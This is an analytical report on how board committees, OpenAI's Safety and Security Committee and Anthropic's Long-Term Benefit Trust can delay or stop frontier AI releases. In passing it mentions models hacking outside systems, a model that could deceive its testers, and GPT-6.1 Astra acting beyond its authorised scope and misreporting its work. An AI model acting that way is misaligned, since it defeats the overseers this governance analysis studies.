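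The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. The committee's first two tasks are to "oversee and receive reports from" the teams that run the controls and the auditors who check them. Receiving reports is the weakest power in the table. "Oversee" suggests a stronger power, but it applies to those teams and auditors. The clause does not mention the managers who decide on a release or require them to tell the committee that they are planning one.

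The third task, to "ensure any issues identified are remediated", is the best textual basis for a power over releases. A committee can hardly ensure that management fixes a fault if management may ignore the committee, so one could argue that the clause implies a power to stop a release. But the clause sets no deadline for the fix and does not make release depend on it. The controls also cover models already in use, so a company could comply by fixing a fault after release.

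Suppose an auditor tells Larch's committee on Monday that the company's monitoring misses one in five attempts by a model to break into other systems, and that management plans to release the model on Friday. The Accord calls on the committee to ensure that the monitoring improves, but it does not require Larch to delay the release until then. The National Law Review also notes that the Accord leaves open how the committee should operate and what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

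A company could fill this gap itself by passing a board resolution that lets the committee forbid a release. Another signatory could give its committee only a quarterly report, and both would comply with the Accord's wording.

The text also does not define what makes a committee independent. This matters at Meta, where the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the stockholders' votes and could replace a director who opposed him. Under the provisions on outside auditors, there is no common auditor or single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, and companies need not publish the auditors' reports, according to the National Law Review.

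Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and provides for no penalties or supervising agency. He suggested a group of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

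### The December milestones

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates, according to CNA (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in xAI's place. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the Accord.

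The White House said the signatories had "committed" to the standards, but used weaker words for the committee. The schedule also allows a company to hire its auditor a month before the committee first meets, in which case management may choose the people who will report to the committee on management's own controls. The committee's first task is to review the company's compliance, and none of the reported milestones requires it to consider a particular model. A company that releases a model in early January can meet every date without the committee having discussed the model.

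Nvidia is an early sign of how a signatory may design such a committee, although for a different risk. Jensen Huang, who signed the Accord for the company, later resigned as chief executive amid scrutiny of its compliance with controls on exports to China. The board then created a three-director committee to oversee that compliance, and compliance staff now report to it and to the interim chief executive. Engadget's *NVIDIA establishes export control committee following Jensen Huang resignation* asked whether the committee could halt a sale that staff had flagged or only refer it to the chief executive and the board. Nvidia did not immediately reply. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, told Engadget it was still unclear how much of the move was theatre rather than a real change of practice.

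### The dispute over self-policing

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reads the Accord as a US decision to stay with self-regulation. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Zuckerberg called the commitments "a significant positive step". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but was more guarded. He called the Accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. He also said that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber and colleagues.

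The main argument for self-policing is that developers have the knowledge to agree on sensible controls now and can improve them as they learn. The National Law Review notes that developers understand their systems in ways regulators may not, and that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete. Yoshino and Lemos also consider legislation slow, though necessary.

The National Law Review argues that a company faces no legal consequence if it abandons a voluntary control when a release becomes urgent, and that an auditor the company hires and pays is in a different position from one a government agency appoints. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, people inside the company had the technical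 knowledge but lacked the power to make management act on it.

The argument from expertise is a good reason to let developers and evaluators design the tests, but a weaker reason to let management alone decide what to do after a bad result. A law could require an independent committee's consent to a release without prescribing any tests. The Accord says that it may in time make sense to codify its steps "into laws or regulations". If Congress enacted the present wording, every covered developer would need a board committee, but that committee would have no express power to stop a release.

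## OpenAI: a nonprofit committee with a right of approval

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that owns the models. The committee's power over releases comes from terms that OpenAI accepted when it restructured in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those terms let the committee halt a release even if the company's own safety rules would allow it. Much less is publicly known about how the committee uses this power.

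### From recommendations to a power of delay

OpenAI's board had power over releases before the SSC existed. In December 2023, a month after the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Under it, executives would decide whether to release a model, and the board could reverse their decision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions*. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman had left by then, so a largely new board received this power.

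When OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024, the committee had a weaker role, which was to make recommendations to the full board on safety and security (Carrier Management, 2024). Its leaders were Altman and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Altman was therefore helping to review decisions he was responsible for as chief executive.

Altman left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board a month earlier, became its chair. D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, served with him. The committee could now delay a release until the company met certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' Dutch report *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. The board defined the committee's authority in a written consent dated 15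 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

Three months later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the committee with little to oversee. A PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review, and California's, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the revised restructuring on 28 October 2025, leaving the nonprofit with a stake of about 26% in the PBC, then worth some $130 billion, and the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors.

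### What California and Delaware secured

California set out its conditions in a memorandum of understanding between its Attorney General and OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the memorandum contain most of the terms relevant to a release. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025), Bonta said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized".

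Under paragraph 8, OpenAI Group's charter requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Directors of a PBC usually balance several interests, but on these issues OpenAI Group's directors may not consider the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". The rule also applies to decisions that the SSC's members make for the committee.

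Suppose the directors are considering a three-month delay that would cost $2 billion in sales. They cannot use stockholders' losses as a reason to reject it, but they can reject it for other reasons. One director could believe that an early release serves the mission because defenders need the model to repair their software before attackers have something similar. Another could argue that the lost revenue would have paid for safety research. This second argument treats profit as a means to the mission, and a court would find it hard to distinguish from the reasoning that paragraph 8 rules out.

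Under paragraph 9, the SSC keeps the authority it received in September 2024, including "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" that OpenAI applies when it develops and deploys models. The nonprofit and the PBC must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must promptly send the contract, and any material amendment, to the attorney general.

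The memorandum adds, however, that the right should be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. OpenAI had described that practice as a power to delay. If the contract preserved it, the SSC's effective approval right could amount to a veto. The difference would matter if the committee were evenly split or had not been told about a release. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which power the committee holds.

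Paragraph 11 is clearer about what the committee can do if it objects. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds in only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model could therefore stay below all of them and still deceive its testers, and the committee could hold it back for that reason. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent.

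Measures short of a halt can also be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity as it generates each token, or small unit of text. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and it adds about 20% to the computing power a model needs. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Under paragraph 11, the SSC could order a measure like this even if management thought it too expensive.

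Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board. The chair may observe all meetings of that board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly receive and anything else they receive about safety. If managers withhold a bad test result from the PBC's directors, paragraph 10 does not entitle the chair to see it. The committee would have to know enough to request it, using its separate power under the Preparedness Framework to require reports from management.

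Paragraph 14 of the memorandum also required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The PBC's board itself decides who qualifies, and the memorandum sets no numerical limits like those in the stock exchanges' rules.

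Delaware obtained similar commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The department's summary includes the mission-only duty, the power to halt a release and the chair's rights to information, but not the contract or an approval right. Both states required a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, but their wording differs slightly. California's memorandum refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which could exclude anyone who joined after OpenAI signed it. Delaware requires two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, who are not on the PBC's board, so someone who joined later would qualify.

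### From the Safety Advisory Group to the SSC

The Preparedness Framework sets out how a release decision reaches the committee. In the version that OpenAI published in April 2025, the procedure has six steps:

1. Staff establish whether the framework covers the planned deployment. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, some internal systems, and updates with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles doubtful cases.
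2. Staff run automated tests and send the SAG a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
3. If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report. It explains how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works, and how much risk remains.
4. The SAG judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited deployment.
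5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
6. The SSC has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

The chief executive has considerable control over the first five steps. The SAG advises him, but he or his designate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision for the group. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster".

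The sixth step is a power of review. Management can release a model without waiting for the SSC, and the board, not the SSC, can reverse a decision. When OpenAI wrote this procedure, a single nonprofit board controlled the whole enterprise. There have been two boards since October 2025, and the procedure does not specify which one has the power to reverse a decision. If the SSC's contract requires the committee's consent before a release, management could follow the framework exactly and still breach the contract.

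The framework also had no finished rules for a model like Astra. It required OpenAI to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level in cybersecurity until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level but, as Not For Private Gain (2026) points out, it classed Astra as Critical without having done so. The coalition argues that the company improvised its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could reply that it had specified safeguards by then, including isolated test environments and encryption of the weights, and so had met the purpose of the rule. But the SSC had no published standard for judging whether those safeguards were adequate.

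When OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, it said most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The April 2025 version was still in force when Not For Private Gain assessed it in early September.

In the April 2025 text, every covered deployment went to the SAG. OpenAI's looser November wording, "may be reviewed", could mean that review is now optional, or that some determinations are too minor to need it. It also doesn't specify who chooses which determinations go to the SAG and the SSC, or whether a model can move from internal to external use before they have finished. A blog post cannot alter the SSC's contract, but "may be reviewed" is an odd way to describe the role of a committee whose approval is necessary.

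The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's document for regulators, has similar wording. *Not For Private Gain* calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will work with outside testers if it judges that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available, whereas under the newer document it "may solicit and obtain input" from them. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document in May, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. That is a fair answer to the charge that one document replaced the other, but OpenAI can still drop the practices that appear only in the older document without breaking its commitments to regulators.

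### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. He testified that there had been no pushback.

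If OpenAI's releases normally wait for the SSC to finish a final review, the committee has something close to a strict approval right in practice, whatever its contract provides. The testimony suggests that the right to ask questions matters more from day to day than the right to refuse, since requests for data caused more delays than formal objections did.

In the quoted testimony, Kolter does not identify the models or explain what worried the committee, and it is unclear whether either delay led to better safeguards. He said the committee requested the delays, and management apparently agreed each time. Managers may respect the committee's judgement, or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to them. Kolter did not describe management refusing a request, which would have tested the committee's authority.

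### Who decided on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Kolter's testimony came before OpenAI's two best-known release decisions of 2026. The first was the September release of Astra, which OpenAI had classed as Critical. It is not publicly known whether the SSC voted on the release, whether it set conditions, or who made the final decision under the Preparedness Framework.

The release of OpenAI's first Critical model was plainly an action relating to safety and security, so the SSC's right of approval should have applied to it under the terms of the restructuring. If the right strictly requires approval, the release complied only if the committee consented, but if it works as a veto, the committee may simply have chosen not to object. There is no evidence that management bypassed the committee, but the public cannot check whether it was consulted.

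OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off in training between models that give up whenever they meet an obstacle, which are too lazy to be useful, and more persistent models, which may do things the user never authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

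The report attributes this decision to the company and does not mention the SSC. Because a manager gave the explanation, management may have stopped the release itself, perhaps before the model reached the committee. The SSC could also have asked for a delay, as it had twice before, and left the announcement to management. If managers acted alone, the decision shows that OpenAI sometimes holds back a model for safety reasons, but not whether the committee could have made them do so.

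### One director in two roles

In early September 2026, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. Two recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer, which Not For Private Gain regards as a possible conflict of interest.

The overlap most weakens the nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's directors, since nearly everyone who would vote on a dismissal is one of those directors. It weakens the approval right less, because the SSC's chair is not on the PBC's board and paragraph 8 requires directors to consider only the mission on safety questions in both roles. In practice, though, a director may approve a PBC budget that assumes an October launch, then have to decide as a member of the SSC whether to delay it.

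The memorandum's remedy is annual training for directors who serve on both boards. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an officer of the for-profit company helps teach these directors to keep their duties separate. In its 2025 statement Not For Private Gain, the coalition doubted that even conscientious directors could do this consistently. It also wants to know whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

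The PBC's stockholders can also remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow equity, the nonprofit's initial 26% stake meant that a removal without its support would have needed about 90% of the other shares, which would be difficult but possible. Stockholders could not remove Kolter this way, but an SSC member who sits on both boards could lose the PBC seat after blocking a lucrative model. The nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

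Not For Private Gain also criticises a warrant that entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the value of the PBC's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition fears that this could bias the SSC towards fast releases. The committee's members would not receive the shares, and paragraph 8 excludes the nonprofit's financial interest as a stockholder along with that of all other stockholders. A member might still reason that a richer foundation could do more good, which is another way financial considerations could re-enter reasoning about the mission.

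### Paul Christiano and the committee's membership

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He is a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He is concerned that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to make the resulting models safe.

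Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. He wants outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify. He was also encouraged that the committee's other members took the issue seriously. Given these views, he is unlikely to approve a release merely because management wants it, and he can read a technical report without relying on a manager's explanation.

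Kolter still has only one vote. OpenAI named D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as his colleagues in 2024, but that list is too old to establish who serves now. If all three remain, the SSC has five members, and those with seats on both boards hold a majority. The memorandum would not prevent this, because it restricts only the chair's outside roles. It also does not guarantee Kolter's position, since it names him as chair only at the time of the restructuring.

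Christiano may also be the second director whom the attorneys general required to serve only on the nonprofit's board by 28 October 2026. His statement mentions only the nonprofit's board, but it does not rule out a seat on the PBC's. If he has no PBC seat, he satisfies Delaware's wording. He satisfies California's only if a "current" director can be someone who joined after the memorandum. On a strict reading, OpenAI would have had to remove an existing director from the PBC's board.

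### Staff, scope and the unpublished contract

A committee of part-time directors needs staff who can examine test results between meetings. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to oversee the PBC, although it had hired people for grants and general operations. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which would be a heavy task for directors without staff. It is not known whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures.

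The nonprofit has the means to correct this. Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, the PBC must provide the employees, research and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. Borrowed employees would know OpenAI's systems well, but they would later return to the managers whose work they had checked. The nonprofit could avoid that problem by hiring its own staff. Transluce's findings will also give the committee some outside evidence, but only on one part of OpenAI's testing.

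A better-staffed committee would still need to know which decisions it is entitled to review. Its approval right covers "PBC actions relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The phrase could also cover a new feature that lets an existing model read a user's email, or a cut in the number of people who investigate misuse. If management classifies such actions as ordinary business, the committee may never hear about them.

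The memorandum links the right to OpenAI's processes for both "model development and deployment", which suggests that the committee's authority extends to training and internal use. A narrower reading is possible because the right must also match earlier practice. In February 2025 OpenAI described the SSC as overseeing "major model releases", so that practice may have excluded smaller updates and most decisions made before release.

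OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the relevant clauses of the contract and the written consent of September 2024, as *Not For Private Gain* has asked. It might have good reasons to withhold details of its security, but it could describe the committee's jurisdiction without revealing them. Users and researchers who would be affected by a bad release currently cannot read the contract, though California's attorney general is entitled to.

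The contract could also change. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain calls for confirmation that the SSC's rights will survive. The nonprofit's power to appoint the PBC's directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, whose rights the PBC cannot weaken without the nonprofit's written approval. The SSC's right instead comes from an agreement between the two organisations, whose boards have mostly the same members. The organisations would have to notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, which gives him time to object but no express power to refuse.

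The PBC's first annual report on its mission could answer several of these questions. The memorandum requires a public report at least once a year, and the first had not appeared by early September 2026. Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for it, including every time the SSC had required a safeguard or delayed a model, the money and staff available to the committee, and how it had learned of safety incidents. The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee.

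On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July and published detailed technical and independent reports.

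## Anthropic: a trust that elects the majority of the board

The main outside check on Anthropic's management is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Those four can overrule management if they vote together. The trustees have to rely on directors to halt a release, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can order a halt itself.

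The terms of this arrangement appear in Anthropic's preliminary *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Anthropic amended it on 2 November, and the final prospectus is dated 18 November, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. The shares, offered at $83, began trading on Nasdaq the next day. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On the day of the listing, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) described the same division of votes among the trust, the founders and the public as the October filing, so the share structure is now in force.

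### The trustees

The LTBT is meant to have five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in Anthropic. A passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*, a sceptical 2024 post, says the company's executives picked the first five. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, in which trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. This keeps management out of later appointments, but a trustee who disagrees with the others could lose the seat within months.

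Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the trust. More recent trustees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Paul Christiano, one of the original five trustees, now sits on OpenAI's SSC.

When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic described the trustees' job as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. They also receive regular safety briefings, can ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and approve the choice of reviewers. These rights should help the trustees learn of a problem early, but none requires management to wait for their consent.

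The trust was due to elect three of the board's five directors by November 2024. Anthropic did not announce that directors appointed by the trust were in the majority until 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The trustees may have been choosing carefully, but their right to elect directors does not affect board votes until those directors take their seats.

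### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | General matters, one vote per share |
| F | A company owned by the founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Election and removal of most of the directors |
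| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The Class T, F and E shares carry no economic rights, so the trust earns nothing from its share if Anthropic releases a profitable model. General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

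Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can control 50.1% of the general vote. Each founder also owns ordinary Class A shares that carry about 1.6% of the total vote, as Financial Express calculates from the prospectus. If all seven vote the same way, they have about 61% of the total vote.

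The founders' economic stakes are small, so without the Class F share they would have only a limited say in a listed company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives this as the reason for the extra votes and compares the arrangement with those at Meta and Snap. Unlike Mark Zuckerberg, whose shares let him choose Meta's whole board, Anthropic's founders have no vote on the trust's four seats.

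Anthropic qualifies for Nasdaq's controlled-company exemption because the trust elects most of the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and corporate governance committee. She cannot use that position to block the trust's choice of directors. But such committees often recommend which directors serve on the board's other committees, so she may have some influence over who supervises safety.

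The founders' control can end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. The whole process takes about a year and a half from the day the number of founders in the LLC falls below three.

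The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, and a disagreement about a model's safety would not normally qualify. Unless the charter makes an exception, the trust would therefore lose its present freedom to dismiss directors just as the founders' departure made it the strongest force in the company.

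### Who can override the trust

Delaware law normally protects a shareholder in the trust's position in two ways. First, the board must propose a change to the charter before stockholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. Second, a class of shares gets its own vote on a change that would harm its rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share.

Anthropic made an exception to this protection from the start, so that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a post that examines the charter in force before the public offering, quotes the thresholds. Stockholders could use either of two routes:

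- holders of 85% of the general voting power could agree, not counting the trust's share; or
- three groups could each agree, namely holders of 75% of the founders' voting shares, half of the Series A preferred stock (an early investors' class), and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

The second route let the founders and each of the two investor groups veto the others. Fortune (2026) called the investors' veto a "kill switch". The paper discussed in that article nonetheless favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's.

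These thresholds depended on classes of preferred stock that are not among the five classes in the October filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the new terms let the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The founders therefore need the Class E vote as well as their own 50.1%. Employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most votes.

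It is hard to predict how these employees would vote in a dispute over safety. Many of them work on the models, and some might know more about the danger than the trustees do, but they also work for the founders. Pledging shares to charity removes a personal motive to keep the share price high, but a donor might still want the charity to receive as much as possible. In any case, the trustees are not secure against the founders, who run the company, make the decisions the trustees are most likely to question, and direct most of the vote that could override them.

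### The safety and risk committee

The board has its own safety and risk committee. According to The Standard, its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has experience with products that need a regulator's approval before sale. Neither man is known as an AI researcher, and the committee would need staff or outside evaluators to interpret a difficult test result.

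The Standard's account of the filing does not mention any power for the committee to refuse a release. Unless the bylaws or a board resolution grant that power, the committee can only oversee risk and ask the full board to intervene. The committee probably meets the White House Accord's call for an independent board committee on AI controls, but the Accord does not give it the power to refuse a release.

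If the board let the two-member committee decide on releases, Delaware's default rules would require both members to attend and agree before it could act. Either member alone could then block a release that needed the committee's approval, or stop the committee from vetoing one.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can have one. According to the prospectus, Liddell proposed to buy about $3 million of shares in the offering, and a donor-advised charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million. Hastings would not profit personally from the fund's shares. Liddell would lose money if a deployment delay lowered the share price, though $3 million may be a modest sum for him.

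### Decisions under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and calls for safeguards in proportion to a model's risk. Under version 2, in force until February 2026, the decision on a covered deployment had four stages:

1. Staff wrote reports on the model's capabilities and, where necessary, on its safeguards.
2. They sought comments from experts inside and outside the company.
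3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were sufficient and whether to deploy.
4. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the LTBT first.

In the fourth stage, the board and the trust had a right to be informed before release, but management did not need an answer from either. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is one of the seven founders. Two members of Founder LLC therefore made the final decision.

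In version 2, Anthropic promised to pause if a bad result called for safeguards it could not put in place. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3 relies more on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports.

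Anthropic can still choose to pause. But when a trustee objects to a release, management can now answer that a rival is close behind, which would not have been a sufficient reason to continue under the old promise. A serious argument for the change is that a pause by one careful developer might only hand the lead to a less careful one. The condition is hard to check from outside, though, because Anthropic has to judge its lead over competitors whose best models may be unreleased.

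The registration statement takes a similar position. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The reported changes in version 3 also leave release decisions with management rather than the board or the trust.

### From an objection to a stop

Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic plans to release a model that Friday, and they think it is unsafe. Assume that three of the five trustees can act for the trust and that Delaware's default voting rules apply to the board. The times in the table are estimates.

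| Step | Votes needed | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees object and advise the board and management to wait | 3 of 5 trustees | Monday |
| The board meets and orders management to hold the model back | 4 of 7 directors, if all attend | One to three days |
| If too few directors agree, the trustees replace those who refuse | 3 of 5 trustees | A day with candidates ready, otherwise weeks |
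| The new board meets and gives the order | 4 of 7 directors, if all attend | One to three days |
| If the chief executive disobeys, the board replaces him | 4 of 7 directors, if all attend | The same meeting or the next |
| Staff cancel the release or take the model offline | None | Minutes to hours |

If all four of the trust's directors share the trustees' concern, the board can stop the release by Wednesday or Thursday. They have to hold a meeting, because directors can act in writing only if all seven consent, and Dario Amodei is one of them. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, so the four also need a bylaw that lets them call a meeting without her.

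The process becomes much slower if one of the four disagrees. The vote is then at best 3–4, and it still fails if the fourth director abstains. Removing this director does not help by itself, because the remaining six could split 3–3 and a tied motion fails. The trustees need a successor who can start at once, read the evidence and vote before Friday. They cannot require the successor to promise that vote, because a director owes duties to the company and must judge the matter independently.

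The trustees may also have trouble replacing one of the four directors. The registration statement says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, and thezvi describes one of the four seats as "trickier" than the others. If the trustees could not quickly replace the director in that seat, that director's refusal alone could defeat them, unless one of the other three directors changed sides.

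With a direct approval right, the trustees could stop the release on Monday by voting against it or by not voting. Management would then have to persuade three trustees before Friday. Under the present structure, the trustees may have to persuade four directors, so the side that wants to wait has to find the time and the votes.

The trustees have some influence even without completing these steps. Directors know who elected them, and a warning from the trustees might persuade the board without a dismissal. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but a board majority it has chosen can. Management therefore has a reason to take the trustees' advice seriously.

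The founders could meanwhile ask the employees to help them override the trust. If this takes a stockholders' meeting, Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice, so they could not finish before Friday. The possibility of an override would matter more in a long dispute. It would also matter more before a dispute if trustees avoided a confrontation because they expected to lose their powers.

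### The dispute over the design

According to thezvi, the founders will "largely run Anthropic indefinitely", and the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke and Cuéllar have run important institutions and can probably recognise a conflict of interest or a badly managed company, but judging whether a model has concealed dangerous abilities from its testers requires different expertise. Christiano, a trustee who had spent his career on that problem, has left.

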